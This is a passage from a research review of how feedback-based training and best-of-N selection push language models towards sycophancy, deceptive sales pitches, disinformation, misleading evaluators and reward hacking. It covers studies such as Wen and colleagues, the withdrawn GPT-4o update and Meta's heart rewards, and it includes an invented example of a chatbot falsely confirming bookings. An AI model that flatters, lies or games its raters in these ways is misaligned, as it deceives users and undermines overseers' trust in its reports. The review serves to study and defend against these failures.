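Some of the figures paired in the abstract come from different runs, which makes the trade-off look closer than it was. The abstract reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The sales figure comes from Llama with rejection fine-tuning, where misrepresentation rose by 5.7%, and the 14.0% comes from Llama with text feedback. The election figures pair Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in disinformation.

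### How strong a preference would be needed

Choosing one message out of two is light optimisation, and this makes it possible to estimate how much the audience must have liked the harmful messages. Let $p$ be the share of harmful messages before training and $w$ the probability that a harmful message beats a harmless one. The winner is harmful if both messages are, or if only one is and it wins. A model that copied the winners perfectly would therefore have the new share

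$$p' = p^2+2p(1-p)\,w = p+p(1-p)(2w-1)$$

Llama's populism rose by 6.2% under rejection fine-tuning, which implies that populist statements won about 54% of their contests with other statements. The rise in Qwen's election disinformation implies a win rate of about 62%. The fall in Llama's social-media disinformation implies 42%, which would mean the audience liked its posts slightly less when they contained an added number. These would be weak preferences, and they could easily differ in direction between models, since an added number may improve one model's posts and clutter another's. Running the probes on the training messages and counting how often the flagged ones won would test these estimates.

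Qwen's rate of social-media disinformation rose above the maximum the formula gives. Even if every post with an added number had won, copying the winners perfectly could at most have doubled the rate, to 3.3%, but rejection fine-tuning raised it to 4.0%. The difference is only about seven posts and may be chance. Alternatively, the model may have generalised, learning a punchier style from the winners and adding numbers as part of that style.

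### A second audience

El and Zou repeated the experiments with personas described only by age, sex, education level, income level and whether they lived in an urban or rural area, without a biography. The trained models again became more popular, by up to 8.8 points. But harm no longer rose as consistently, and the results differed by method. Rejection fine-tuning increased harm in five of ten cases and text feedback in eight. The average relative change was about −1% for rejection fine-tuning and +17% for text feedback.

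The methods differed most clearly on Qwen's social-media posts, where the rate of disinformation fell from 2.70% to 2.38% with rejection fine-tuning but rose to 4.79% with text feedback. El and Zou suggest that populist and exaggerated language appeals to almost everybody, while the appeal of disinformation may depend on a reader's worldview, which the demographic profiles leave out. That might explain differences between audiences, but it doesn't explain the difference between methods. Text feedback trains on 20 comments for every winning message, so it may have moved the model further from its starting point. Learning to write in the voices of 20 invented people could also have made the model less faithful to the source text, regardless of what those people preferred.

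The runs with the second audience also give a rough measure of the noise. An untrained model isn't told who will read its messages, so its results should be the same in both sets of runs. Yet untrained Llama used populist language in 23.02% of its statements in one set and 20.87% in the other, a larger difference than the increase that either method produced in Llama with the first audience. Llama's social-media disinformation fell with both audiences, but text feedback reduced it more with the first, and rejection fine-tuning reduced it more with the second (25.1% against 3.4%). Each combination had only one training run, so differences of this size are weak evidence that the methods differ.

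### What 925 human choices confirm

El and Zou tested whether the gains depended on the simulated audience by showing 49 pairs of sales pitches to people recruited through Prolific. Each pair had one pitch from Llama before training and one from Llama after training with text feedback, which had gained 5.93 points in simulation. People preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), very close to the simulated result. The reported $p$-value of $1.6\times10^{-4}$ is probably too small, because it was calculated as if the choices were independent, although only 38 people made them, all about the same 49 pairs.

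The check confirms that training on simulated shoppers can make pitches more attractive to real ones, but it does not show that real people reward deception. The misrepresentation probe had flagged 2.6% of this model's pitches. At that rate, about one of the 49 pitches would be deceptive, so nearly all of the preference must have come from something else, such as livelier writing. The check also does not cover elections, social media or rejection fine-tuning. El and Zou note that real users could use outside knowledge and penalise invented facts, which might reduce the harm.

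### Training without a policy gradient

Neither method uses a policy gradient, the type of reinforcement learning update behind PPO and GRPO, which raises or lowers the probability of freshly sampled answers according to their reward. El and Zou's models imitated a fixed set of winning messages, and harm still rose in most cases with the first audience. Harm can therefore rise without sampling during training or explicit penalties for bad answers.

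Rejection fine-tuning is closer to reinforcement learning than it looks, however. El and Zou equate it with STaR, a method for teaching models to reason. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) show that the method approximates a policy gradient. If successful answers have a reward of 1 and failed ones a reward of 0, the failed answers add nothing to the gradient, so training only makes the successful ones more likely. *RL-STaR* (2024) argues that the training dynamics of STaR and policy-gradient methods still differ fundamentally. STaR also repeats the sampling until performance stops improving, whereas El and Zou's version stops after one round. The losses for rejection fine-tuning and text feedback are even closer to each other than to a policy gradient, because the text feedback loss includes the entire rejection fine-tuning loss. Similar results from both are therefore weak evidence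 about optimisation methods in general.

El and Zou leave DPO and GRPO to future work. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports experiments on customer-service agents with both methods and a form of rejection fine-tuning. The agent knows that the customer is entitled to something the company would rather not give, such as a refund to their card instead of store credit. Llama-3.1-8B lied in 51% of these conversations before training. After training that rewarded the company's preferred outcome, it lied in 52% with rejection fine-tuning, 50% with DPO and 53% with GRPO, and none of these changes was statistically clear.

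This does not contradict El and Zou, whose largest increase was 3.3 points, because the confidence intervals extend about eight points or more in each direction. Training also lasted just 50 steps of GRPO, and only 10% of the untrained model's conversations reached the outcome the company wanted, so there were few successes to learn from.

Some of these customer-service agents were trained by rejection fine-tuning, using a judge's verdict on whether the agent had lied. When agents lied without any business incentive, their lies succeeded 41% of the time before training, 77% after training towards lying and 76% after training towards honesty. Since opposite rewards led to almost the same increase, fine-tuning on these conversations probably caused it by itself. A similar side effect could account for some of the added harm in *Moloch's Bargain*, which compares its trained models only with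 untrained ones. Training another model on randomly chosen messages would show how much of that harm comes from what the audience preferred.

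## Best-of-N: selecting answers without training

Fine-tuning can change a model in ways unrelated to the feedback, as happened with the customer-service agents. Best-of-N sampling avoids this problem because it leaves the model unchanged, so any change in what users see comes from the scores and the selection.

### Replies that keep people talking

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how Chai Research used best-of-N in its app, where people chat with bots that act as friends, mentors or fictional characters. The chatbot was GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters that the company had fine-tuned on novels because ordinary dialogue data made it bland. It wrote four candidate replies to each message, a smaller reward model scored them, and the user saw the highest-scoring one.

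The reward model learned mostly from what users did. Irvine and colleagues tried three kinds of label. Under the first, a reply is good if the user then sends at least one or two more messages. Under the second, it is good unless the user presses the button for a different reply. The third uses star ratings, which the app requests for 5% of replies. Users directly express approval only through the star ratings. Under the first kind of label, a reply that makes it awkward to leave is rewarded as much as one that is fun to read.

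To test the reward models, they randomly assigned users to a chatbot with or without one. Training on 12 million examples with the first kind of label made the average conversation 51% longer, against 21% with the second. Star ratings added at most 10%, perhaps because 84% of them were already the maximum of four stars. A longer test followed new users for thirty days, with at least 10,000 people in each group:

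| A reply counts as good if the user | Change in conversation length | Change in share of users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| does both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Each retention figure is uncertain by about 4.5 points, so the gap between the first two rows is suggestive but not conclusive. All three groups had the same chatbot and selection method, so changing the label alone produced longer conversations in one group and, it seems, more returning users in another. The abstract reports conversations up to 70% longer, which is more than any single comparison in the results. That figure may combine the best reward model with a larger $N$.

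Going from 4 candidates to 16 lengthened conversations by a further 14%. Irvine and colleagues stayed with four because more candidates require more computing and make people wait, and each extra second of delay shortened conversations by about 3%. Selecting from four candidates is very light optimisation for a single reply, since it can make that reply at most four times as frequent. But the system selects again at every turn, so over ten turns it can make a particular sequence of replies up to $4^{10}$ (about a million) times as likely, if the user's messages stay the same.

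None of these measurements concerns harm. Someone who talks for longer may be enjoying a story, or may find it hard to leave a companion that begs them to stay. Irvine and colleagues don't report whether the selected replies were more flattering, dishonest or clingy than the rejected ones, or how people who used the chatbots heavily felt after a month. They released the conversations and labels, so other researchers could check whether replies that plead with the user to stay get higher scores. Until someone does, the Chai results are good evidence that selection changes how real people behave, but they don't show whether it does so through feedback gaming.

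Irvine and colleagues saw best-of-N as a first step towards PPO. They also planned a "data fly-wheel", in which the latest conversations would train the chatbot and the reward model in turn. Whatever the selection favoured would then enter the chatbot's weights, whereas a company that only uses best-of-N can restore the old behaviour by switching it off.

### When the score favours agreement

Shapira and colleagues measured a harmful behaviour directly, though with reward models in place of live users. In their factual questions, the user either suggests a wrong answer ("I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure") or objects to a correct one. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers when told to agree with the user and 64 when told to correct him. Three public reward models, with between 0.4 and 7 billion parameters, scored the answers.

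Agreeing with the user scored higher on average on 30–40% of prompts. This share was about the same for the largest reward model as for the smallest, and slightly higher when the user objected to an earlier answer than when the user suggested an answer.

Shapira and colleagues then split the prompts into two groups by whether agreeing or correcting answers scored higher, and ran best-of-N on a different model without telling it to agree with or correct the user. As $N$ grew, the selected answers agreed with the user's mistake more often on prompts where agreement scored higher, and less often on the others. So best-of-N can increase or reduce sycophancy without changing the model's weights.

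The theorem on best-of-N makes this result unsurprising if the two models give similar answers. The experiment also shows that a score gap measured on one model's instructed answers can predict how selection changes another model's ordinary answers. A developer could therefore look for risky prompts before switching on best-of-N. It would be important to check prompts separately, because selection could reduce the overall rate of agreement while increasing it on, say, a third of prompts, where users would get worse answers.

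Shapira and colleagues also compared their starting model with a public version of it trained with PPO. The PPO version was more sycophantic across the full set of prompts. This fits the idea that optimisation can increase sycophancy, but it is weak evidence about how PPO compares with best-of-N. On most prompts the reward scores favoured correction, so moderate optimisation against these reward models might well have lowered the overall rate of sycophancy. The PPO version may also have learned from a different reward model, and may have moved much further from the starting model than best-of-N did.

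### The same preference model with two methods

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* comes closer to comparing methods, because it uses Claude 2's preference model for both best-of-N and reinforcement learning. It covers three kinds of sycophancy. Feedback sycophancy means judging a text more kindly when the user likes it. Answer sycophancy means changing a factual answer to suit the user's belief. Mimicry sycophancy means repeating the user's mistake, such as attributing a John Donne poem to Sylvia Plath because the user did.

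For best-of-N, the researchers drew up to 32 answers from a version of Claude 1.3 trained only to be helpful. Answer and mimicry sycophancy fell as $N$ grew. For reinforcement learning, they tracked Claude 2 during its training and found that feedback and mimicry sycophancy rose. Mimicry sycophancy therefore moved in opposite directions under the two methods, though both used the same preference model.

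The method may have caused this difference, but so may other factors. The starting models differed, the reinforcement learning used its own mix of prompts, and the amount of optimisation probably differed too. When no answers tie, best-of-$N$ has a KL divergence from the starting model of $\log N-(N-1)/N$, which is only 2.5 for 32 samples, and reinforcement learning can move much further from it. If the preference model gave most sycophantic answers low scores but a few skilful ones very high scores, mild optimisation could reduce sycophancy while strong optimisation increased it. The paper says the effects depend on details of the optimisation approach and leaves that interaction to future work.

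The preference model's scores can be biased even when best-of-N reduces sycophancy. The researchers made a second version of the model by prefacing each conversation with a request for truthful answers and the assistant's promise to comply. Selecting with this version gave less sycophantic answers than selecting with the ordinary one.

A harder test used a helpful-only model instructed to be sycophantic. For each of the most difficult misconceptions, the Claude 2 preference model chose from 4,096 of its answers. About 75% of the chosen answers were sycophantic, compared with about 25% when the choice was made by an ideal judge that always prefers the truth. The ideal judge chooses a sycophantic answer only when none of the 4,096 refutes the misconception, so that 25% reflects a lack of truthful samples. For roughly another 50% of the misconceptions, a truthful answer was available but the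 preference model chose a sycophantic one.

Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began, so earlier training probably contributed. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) looked for the source of sycophancy by running three tests on three families of open models (SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3) after each stage of training. On average, the models were about as sycophantic after instruction fine-tuning as after preference training, which used DPO in two families and a related method in the third. Preference training increased sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

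One of the largest increases came after preference training, when OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions rose from 82% to 94% in a final stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which are based on things like checkable answers. Ratings that favour flattery can't easily explain this increase.

Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training plays a secondary role in sycophancy. This doesn't contradict the results of Shapira and colleagues, who study what happens when a score favours agreement rather than where agreement first comes from. But Yang and colleagues' conclusion does mean that sycophantic answers are usually common among the candidates in best-of-N, so chance does little to protect against selecting one.

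### When more selection pleases people less

When optimisation against a reward model goes too far, people like the answers less. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this over-optimisation for best-of-N and PPO in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and called its scores the gold scores. They had this model compare 100,000 pairs of answers and trained reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on its choices. They then optimised against the trained models and tracked the gold score.

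Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. With the starting gold score set to zero, two formulas fitted the results:

$$R_{\mathrm{BoN}}(d)=d\,(a_{\mathrm{BoN}}-b_{\mathrm{BoN}}\,d),\qquad R_{\mathrm{PPO}}(d)=d\,(a_{\mathrm{PPO}}-b_{\mathrm{PPO}}\log d)$$

The coefficients $a$ and $b$ come from fitting the curves and are unrelated to the KL weight. Roughly, $a$ describes how fast optimisation improves the gold score, and $b$ describes how fast the reward model's errors reduce that improvement. Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trial and error rather than deriving them from theory. They chose the best-of-N formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then successfully predicted the gold score for up to 60,000. The PPO formula probably fails very close to the starting model, where its slope would be infinite.

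Setting the derivatives to zero gives the peak of each gold score. For best-of-N, the score peaks at $d=a/(2b)$ and falls back to the starting model's level at twice that distance. For PPO, it peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$ and falls back to that level at about 2.7 times the peak distance. Both methods can therefore become worse than the starting model while the reward model's score keeps rising.

At equal KL divergence, best-of-N initially gives higher true quality than PPO, because PPO needs far more divergence to reach the same gold score. At larger divergences, PPO can overtake best-of-N, whose quality has begun to fall while PPO's is still improving.

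Best-of-N scores close to the highest possible for its KL divergence. If scores are normally distributed and contain no errors, the best of 16 answers scores 1.77 standard deviations above average, at a KL divergence of 1.84. Aouad and colleagues proved that no procedure can exceed 1.92 standard deviations at that divergence. PPO can change things that don't affect the score, such as incidental wording, and those changes increase the divergence without raising the score. For this reason, Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare how strongly different methods optimise. When they instead compared answers with equal reward-model scores, the methods looked much more alike. PPO had a lower gold score than best-of-N at first but later reached a higher peak.

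This warning also applies to the comparison of PPO and DPO on the shopping task. Two chatbots with equal KL divergence may have been under different optimisation pressure, so it would be better to compare them at equal customer ratings too. In Liang and colleagues' results, the ratings were nearly equal, but so close to the maximum that a tiny difference in ratings could correspond to a large difference in pressure.

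DPO has no separate reward model, but it still seems prone to over-optimisation. Aouad and colleagues cite Rafailov and colleagues (2024), who found the same rise and fall in methods that train directly on preferences. This can happen because the policy's own log-ratios serve as the reward in DPO's loss, so a mistaken preference learned from too few comparisons can go straight into the policy.

Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, and that beyond this, more comparisons gave higher gold scores and less over-optimisation. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting the KL divergence grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Since the divergence of best-of-N is roughly $\log N$, the number of samples should then grow as a power of the number of comparisons.

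### Bad predictions and bad ratings

The gold score in these experiments represents what the rater thinks of an answer. It cannot reveal whether the rater was deceived. Over-optimisation and feedback gaming can therefore happen at different points in the same system, as an invented example shows. Suppose that a booking fails and the chatbot's possible answers come in three kinds:

| Answer | Share before selection | Reward model's score | User's actual rating |
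|---|---|---|---|
| Admits the failure | 89.9% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Falsely confirms the booking | 10% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Cheerful nonsense | 0.1% | 0.95 | 0.10 |

The reward model is right about the first two kinds of answer and badly wrong about the third. Best-of-N then gives these results:

| $N$ | Honest answers | False confirmations | Nonsense | Average user rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.9% | 10.0% | 0.1% | 0.35 |
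| 16 | 18.2% | 80.2% | 1.6% | 0.70 |
| 41 | 1.3% | 94.7% | 4.0% | 0.77 |
| 256 | 0.0% | 77.4% | 22.6% | 0.64 |
| 4,096 | 0.0% | 1.7% | 98.3% | 0.11 |

Users' ratings improve up to 41 samples and then fall, which is over-optimisation. But honest answers become rarer as soon as there is any selection, and at 41 samples about 95% of the answers are lies. A developer who watched only the ratings would think 41 samples was ideal.

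A better reward model would make this worse. If it scored the nonsense correctly, the ratings would no longer collapse, and with 256 samples practically every answer would be a false confirmation. Gao and colleagues found that more data makes a reward model safer to optimise, but that is reassuring only when the raters are right. At Chai, training the reward model on ten times as much data added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length. If some of that gain came from manipulation, better prediction would have helped the system select more manipulative answers.

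### Gentler selection and cautious scoring

Several changes to best-of-N aim to stop it from exploiting a reward model's errors. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* studies soft best-of-N, which chooses at random among the $N$ answers but favours those with higher scores:

$$\Pr(\text{show } y_i)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_i)/\beta}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{r(x,y_j)/\beta}}$$

When $\beta$ is very small this is ordinary best-of-N, and when $\beta$ is very large it amounts to showing a random answer.

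The same paper introduces best-of-Poisson, in which the number of samples is one plus a random draw from a Poisson distribution. The mean of that distribution is the method's only setting. If the scores are uniformly distributed, the method's KL divergence is within 0.007 of the lowest possible for the average score it achieves.

The paper then gives a procedure, HedgeTune, for choosing how hard to optimise. HedgeTune needs a sample of answers with both reward-model scores and true scores, which it uses to search for the point beyond which more optimisation would lower the true score. Under the paper's assumptions, the true score changes direction at most once as optimisation increases, so it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

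Whether this reduces gaming depends on what the developer uses as the true score. In the booking example, the user's rating rises and then falls as the number of samples grows, so tuning ordinary best-of-N for ratings would lead to 41 samples and a chatbot that nearly always lies. Tuning for honesty would lead to a single sample, which means no selection, because the share of honest answers falls throughout.

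Soft best-of-N offers some protection against weak biases because it takes the size of the score gap into account. In the earlier example, where 10% of a chatbot's answers flatter, best-of-16 raises flattery to 81% however small the gap. With a gap of 0.01, soft best-of-N with 16 samples and $\beta=0.1$ raises it only to about 11%. This could matter in practice, because people's average preference for agreeable answers appears to be small. The protection is much weaker against answers users strongly prefer. With a gap of 0.3, soft best-of-N raises flattery to 57%, and the gap in favour of a false booking confirmation could be larger than 0.3.

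Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, change the scores instead. Their method lowers the score of unusual answers, on the assumption that the reward model is reliable for typical answers and unreliable for strange ones. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of an answer, using typical answers as examples. When the network predicts badly, the answer is probably unlike those examples, so the method subtracts a penalty:

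$$r_{\text{cautious}}(x,y)=\hat r(x,y)-\lambda\,\lVert P(x,y)-T(x,y)\rVert^2$$

Here $\hat r$ is the reward model's score, $T$ its internal representation, $P$ the network's prediction of $T$, and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty.

The tests used reasoning problems with known answers and a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, ordinary best-of-N reached 79.3% accuracy at its best number of samples but fell to 71.5% at 512 samples. With the penalty, accuracy at 512 samples was 81.1%. On a set of harder reasoning tasks, accuracy fell from 17.3% to 1.7% with ordinary selection, but only to 11.0% with the combined score. Ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical answer gave 22.1%, which suggests that this reward model was of little use on those tasks.

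The correct answers to these problems do not depend on anybody's approval. A false booking confirmation could defeat the method because it uses the same words as an honest one. Cautious scoring would probably remove the cheerful nonsense from the invented example but leave the lies. It might even penalise an honest admission of failure if such admissions were rare in the typical answers it learned from. Feedback gaming can violate Yu and colleagues' assumption that the reward model is approximately right about typical answers.

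Changing what the score rewards seems more promising. The request for truthfulness placed before the conversation reduced sycophancy without changing the sampling. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), cited by Shapira and colleagues, also reduced sycophancy under best-of-N by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward. This requires the developer to know which kind of approval should not count. A detector that looks for agreement with the user's beliefs would miss the false booking confirmation, because the customer never said he believed he had a ticket.

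## Reinforcement learning on feedback from real people

Williams, Liang, El and their colleagues all trained their chatbots on simulated raters. In other cases the feedback came from real people, including the users of ChatGPT and Meta AI. These cases can show whether people reward misleading or flattering answers, and one shows how a chatbot's behaviour changes as users' reactions are given more weight. But none of the developers compared two optimisation methods on the same feedback, so we cannot tell from these cases whether another method would have had the same result.

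### Evaluators with little time to check

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, used PPO on two tasks that are hard to check quickly. In the reading task, the model answers a question on a passage of about 5,000 tokens by choosing one of two options and arguing for it. In the programming task, it writes a Python program. The program counts as correct only if it passes all the tests for that problem, and each problem has 34 tests on average.

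In the reading task, Wen and colleagues used two reward models in separate runs. One was trained on people's verdicts on arguments of this kind, the other on 38,716 comparisons by visitors to Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model. A pilot study had shown that people mostly check a program with two or three simple tests, so they rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This rule agreed with the evaluators' verdicts almost as well as the evaluators agreed with each other (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63).

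Thirty-five freelancers then judged the reading answers. They could see the passage and had three minutes for each answer. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests. The evaluators did not know whether an answer came from before or after PPO, and they earned more money for correct verdicts.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
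|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model from Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, reward model from verdicts on arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly changed in any of the three runs. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so the evaluators were approving more wrong answers than before. In the second run, their verdicts were right less than half the time.

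The trained reading model invented statistics and quotations that the evaluators found more convincing than the untrained model's inventions. It also argued consistently for one option, while the untrained model sometimes switched between the two. The trained programming model wrote tangled, hard-to-read code. One of its programs passed all four tests that an evaluator wrote, but only 26.8% of the full set.

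These evaluators had no reason to want good news, and they lost money when the model fooled them. It could fool them because they lacked the time to check its output, much as the simulated shoppers lacked the product information. This makes them more like paid annotators than like users who ask for advice and hope to hear that they are right.

Wen and colleagues also ran PPO with correctness as the reward. Correctness improved, approval rose slightly or fell, and approval of wrong answers increased much less. This control changes only the reward and keeps the method, so it is good evidence that the flawed reward caused the misleading answers. The evidence is weaker for the reading task, because the new reward there covered only the chosen option, not the argument. The resulting arguments were mostly unconvincing, and many evaluators said they were unsure. A reward for both the right option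 and a convincing argument might have misled people more.

### The missing stories

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute this evidence in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. Carroll also worked on the original experiment with KTO. The three researchers set out to extend Wen and colleagues' work and noticed that the trained model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

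The training code cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens. According to GPT-4o, the remaining text did not contain enough information to settle 86–88% of the questions. The reward models were not given the story, so they could not check answers against it. The model therefore had little chance of learning the right answers, but a confident argument could still earn a high score. Wen and colleagues told the critics that they had limited the information deliberately, since real evaluators cannot check everything. Chandna and colleagues reply that the paper does not mention this.

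They then fixed one of the three runs, the one with the general reward model. They switched to Llama 3.1, which can read whole stories, gave the reward model the story as well, and had the model write its argument before its answer. PPO now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they went back to the shortened stories but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose.

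That last run weakens part of Chandna and colleagues' critique, the claim that the missing text entirely explains the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy. The pattern did not appear in this run even though the text was still missing, so the newer model or the change in answer format must have mattered too. Wen and colleagues' control also complicates the explanation, because correctness improved when PPO rewarded it directly, presumably with the same shortened stories.

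The repaired run also had no human evaluators. The model still got 28% of the questions wrong after training, and its arguments for those answers may have become more convincing. Wen and colleagues' most striking result was about such wrong answers, so the critique casts doubt on that result without testing it directly.

The programming result looks more reliable, because the code cut off part of the problem description in only about 30% of cases. However, a limit of 384 tokens on the model's programs may have encouraged dense code that people find hard to check.

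PPO produced both the misleading model and the repaired one, although Chandna and colleagues had to retune the KL penalty and several other settings. Choosing the right option was a good way to raise the score when the whole story was available, but when most of it was missing, almost the only way was to argue more persuasively. Whether a method finds manipulative answers may therefore depend on how easily it can raise the score by honest means, which varies with the task and the model as well as the feedback. For example, the booking tool in Williams and colleagues' study always fails, so the model has no honest way to please the customer.

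### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. On the night of Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

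In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI explained the episode by saying that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change was an additional reward based on thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it can favour agreeable answers.

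OpenAI discloses only the basic steps of the algorithm. The model writes answers to a prompt, a weighted set of reward signals is used to rate them, and an update makes high-rated answers more likely and low-rated ones less likely. PPO and GRPO both fit that description. OpenAI does not disclose any reward weights, KL penalty or training length, and it does not mention a new optimiser.

An invented example shows how a new reward could reverse a model's behaviour while the optimiser stays the same. Suppose that a chatbot flatters in 10% of its answers, that the primary reward scores flattery 0.3 below honesty, and that a thumbs reward scores it 0.5 above. If the thumbs make up a share $w$ of the total reward, the advantage of flattery is

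$$-0.3\,(1-w)+0.5\,w \;=\; 0.8\,w-0.3$$

which turns positive once $w$ exceeds 37.5%. KL-penalised training at $\beta=0.05$ would bring flattery down to 3% with $w=30\%$ and up to 45% with $w=50\%$. Halving $\beta$ would push each rate further in the same direction, to 1% and 86%. Here the mix of rewards determines whether flattery rises or falls, and the optimisation pressure determines how far.

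OpenAI's explanation has this form and is plausible, but the company calls it an early assessment and has not published a comparison in which it removed only the thumbs reward. Longer or less restrained training on the old rewards could have had a similar effect, because strong optimisation can increase a kind of flattery that mild optimisation reduces. It is also unclear how new the feedback was. In its first post, OpenAI describes thumbs ratings as part of how it normally shapes its models, but in its second it calls the thumbs reward additional. Perhaps the ratings had previously entered training in some other way.

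So the evidence favours a change in the rewards, rather than in the optimiser, as the explanation, but it does not identify the thumbs reward as the cause. It also does not show how strongly that reward favoured flattery, because neither post gives a measured rate of sycophancy before or after the update.

A test before the release provides more direct evidence of what users reward. OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, judging by their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between side-by-side answers and their usage. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no test for sycophancy, and it went ahead because of the users' response. Those users were judging the whole update, so they may have liked its other improvements and tolerated the flattery. Even so, their approval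 did not alert OpenAI to the problem, just as the human shoppers' first ratings did not show that a chatbot had misled them.

### Hearts for Meta AI

Users of Meta's chatbot can press and hold a reply to give it a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models to earn more of these hearts and tested them on live users. The paper discloses much more than OpenAI does about the feedback and the optimiser.

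Only about 0.1% of replies receive a heart. Han and colleagues chose this signal partly because it correlates with users returning. A share of hearts 10 percentage points higher on a user's first day was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs up. They trained a reward model on a million replies, a tenth of them with hearts, to predict how likely a reply is to get one. Given one reply with a heart and one without, the model scores the one with the heart higher about 85% of the time. Its average scores for ten earlier models also had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in hearts that those models had produced in live tests.

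The starting model was a 70-billion-parameter Llama. Two other reward models, trained on annotators' judgements, scored helpfulness and safety. Each of the three reward models had its own set of prompts. The optimiser, CRRAFT (Calibrated-Regularized Reward Ranking Finetuning), has the model write four answers to a prompt and trains it on the selected one, with a KL penalty. It is closer to expert iteration than to PPO. Training took about 10,000 steps.

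Three versions differed only in the weight on hearts. The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts from live users | Helpfulness score | Safety violations in tests | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

The largest gain is 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies. The 95% confidence interval is about 19% to 37% for that gain and about 1% to 19% for the smaller one. Both intervals are probably too narrow, because Han and colleagues assigned whole users to a version but treated every prompt as independent.

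Tripling the weight roughly tripled the gain in hearts and more than tripled the loss of helpfulness. In their introduction, Han and colleagues say that helpfulness and safety were maintained alongside the 28% gain, which is hard to reconcile with a 16% fall in the helpfulness score. Safety violations rose by a similar amount at both weights. People rarely give hearts to refusals, and the researchers found that filtering the training data barely reduced the reward model's bias against refusals.

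The replies became more cheerful but did not get longer. Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, and the version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye at every turn to a user who had typed gibberish. This was probably because people often give a heart as they leave. Messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as the average message to have a heart, so the reward model learned to score farewells higher.

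Han and colleagues call this reward hacking, but whether the model is exploiting the reward model or the users depends on whether unprompted goodbyes earn extra hearts. If they don't, the reward model has wrongly treated a correlation between goodbyes and hearts as causal, and the model is exploiting that error. If people do respond to a warm goodbye with a heart even when they had more to ask, the model is exploiting the users themselves. Comparing the hearts on unprompted goodbyes with those on ordinary replies would show which explanation is right. The overall rise in hearts doesn't, because it could come entirely from the more cheerful tone.

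Chai Research rewarded replies that kept people talking, and its conversations grew longer. Meta's label had almost the opposite effect, and its model became quicker to end conversations. Both systems chose the best of four candidate replies, Meta's for training and Chai's for display. The two products and their starting models differ in many ways, but each result is what one would expect from its label.

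Of the three cases, Meta's experiment shows most clearly how behaviour changes with the strength of the incentive, because its three versions had the same training apart from one weight. That weight is part of the objective, however, and raising it makes hearts more important relative to helpfulness and also makes the total reward larger relative to the KL penalty. Han and colleagues did not run PPO or DPO with the same reward, so we cannot tell whether those methods would have produced more or fewer goodbyes for the same number of hearts.

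These figures also do not establish how much the hearts rewarded deception. The reward model was poor at distinguishing factual from non-factual replies, so it would give little protection against a warmly worded falsehood. But Han and colleagues looked mainly at tone, helpfulness and safety, and did not test whether the trained versions told more lies.

### What developers disclosed in 2026

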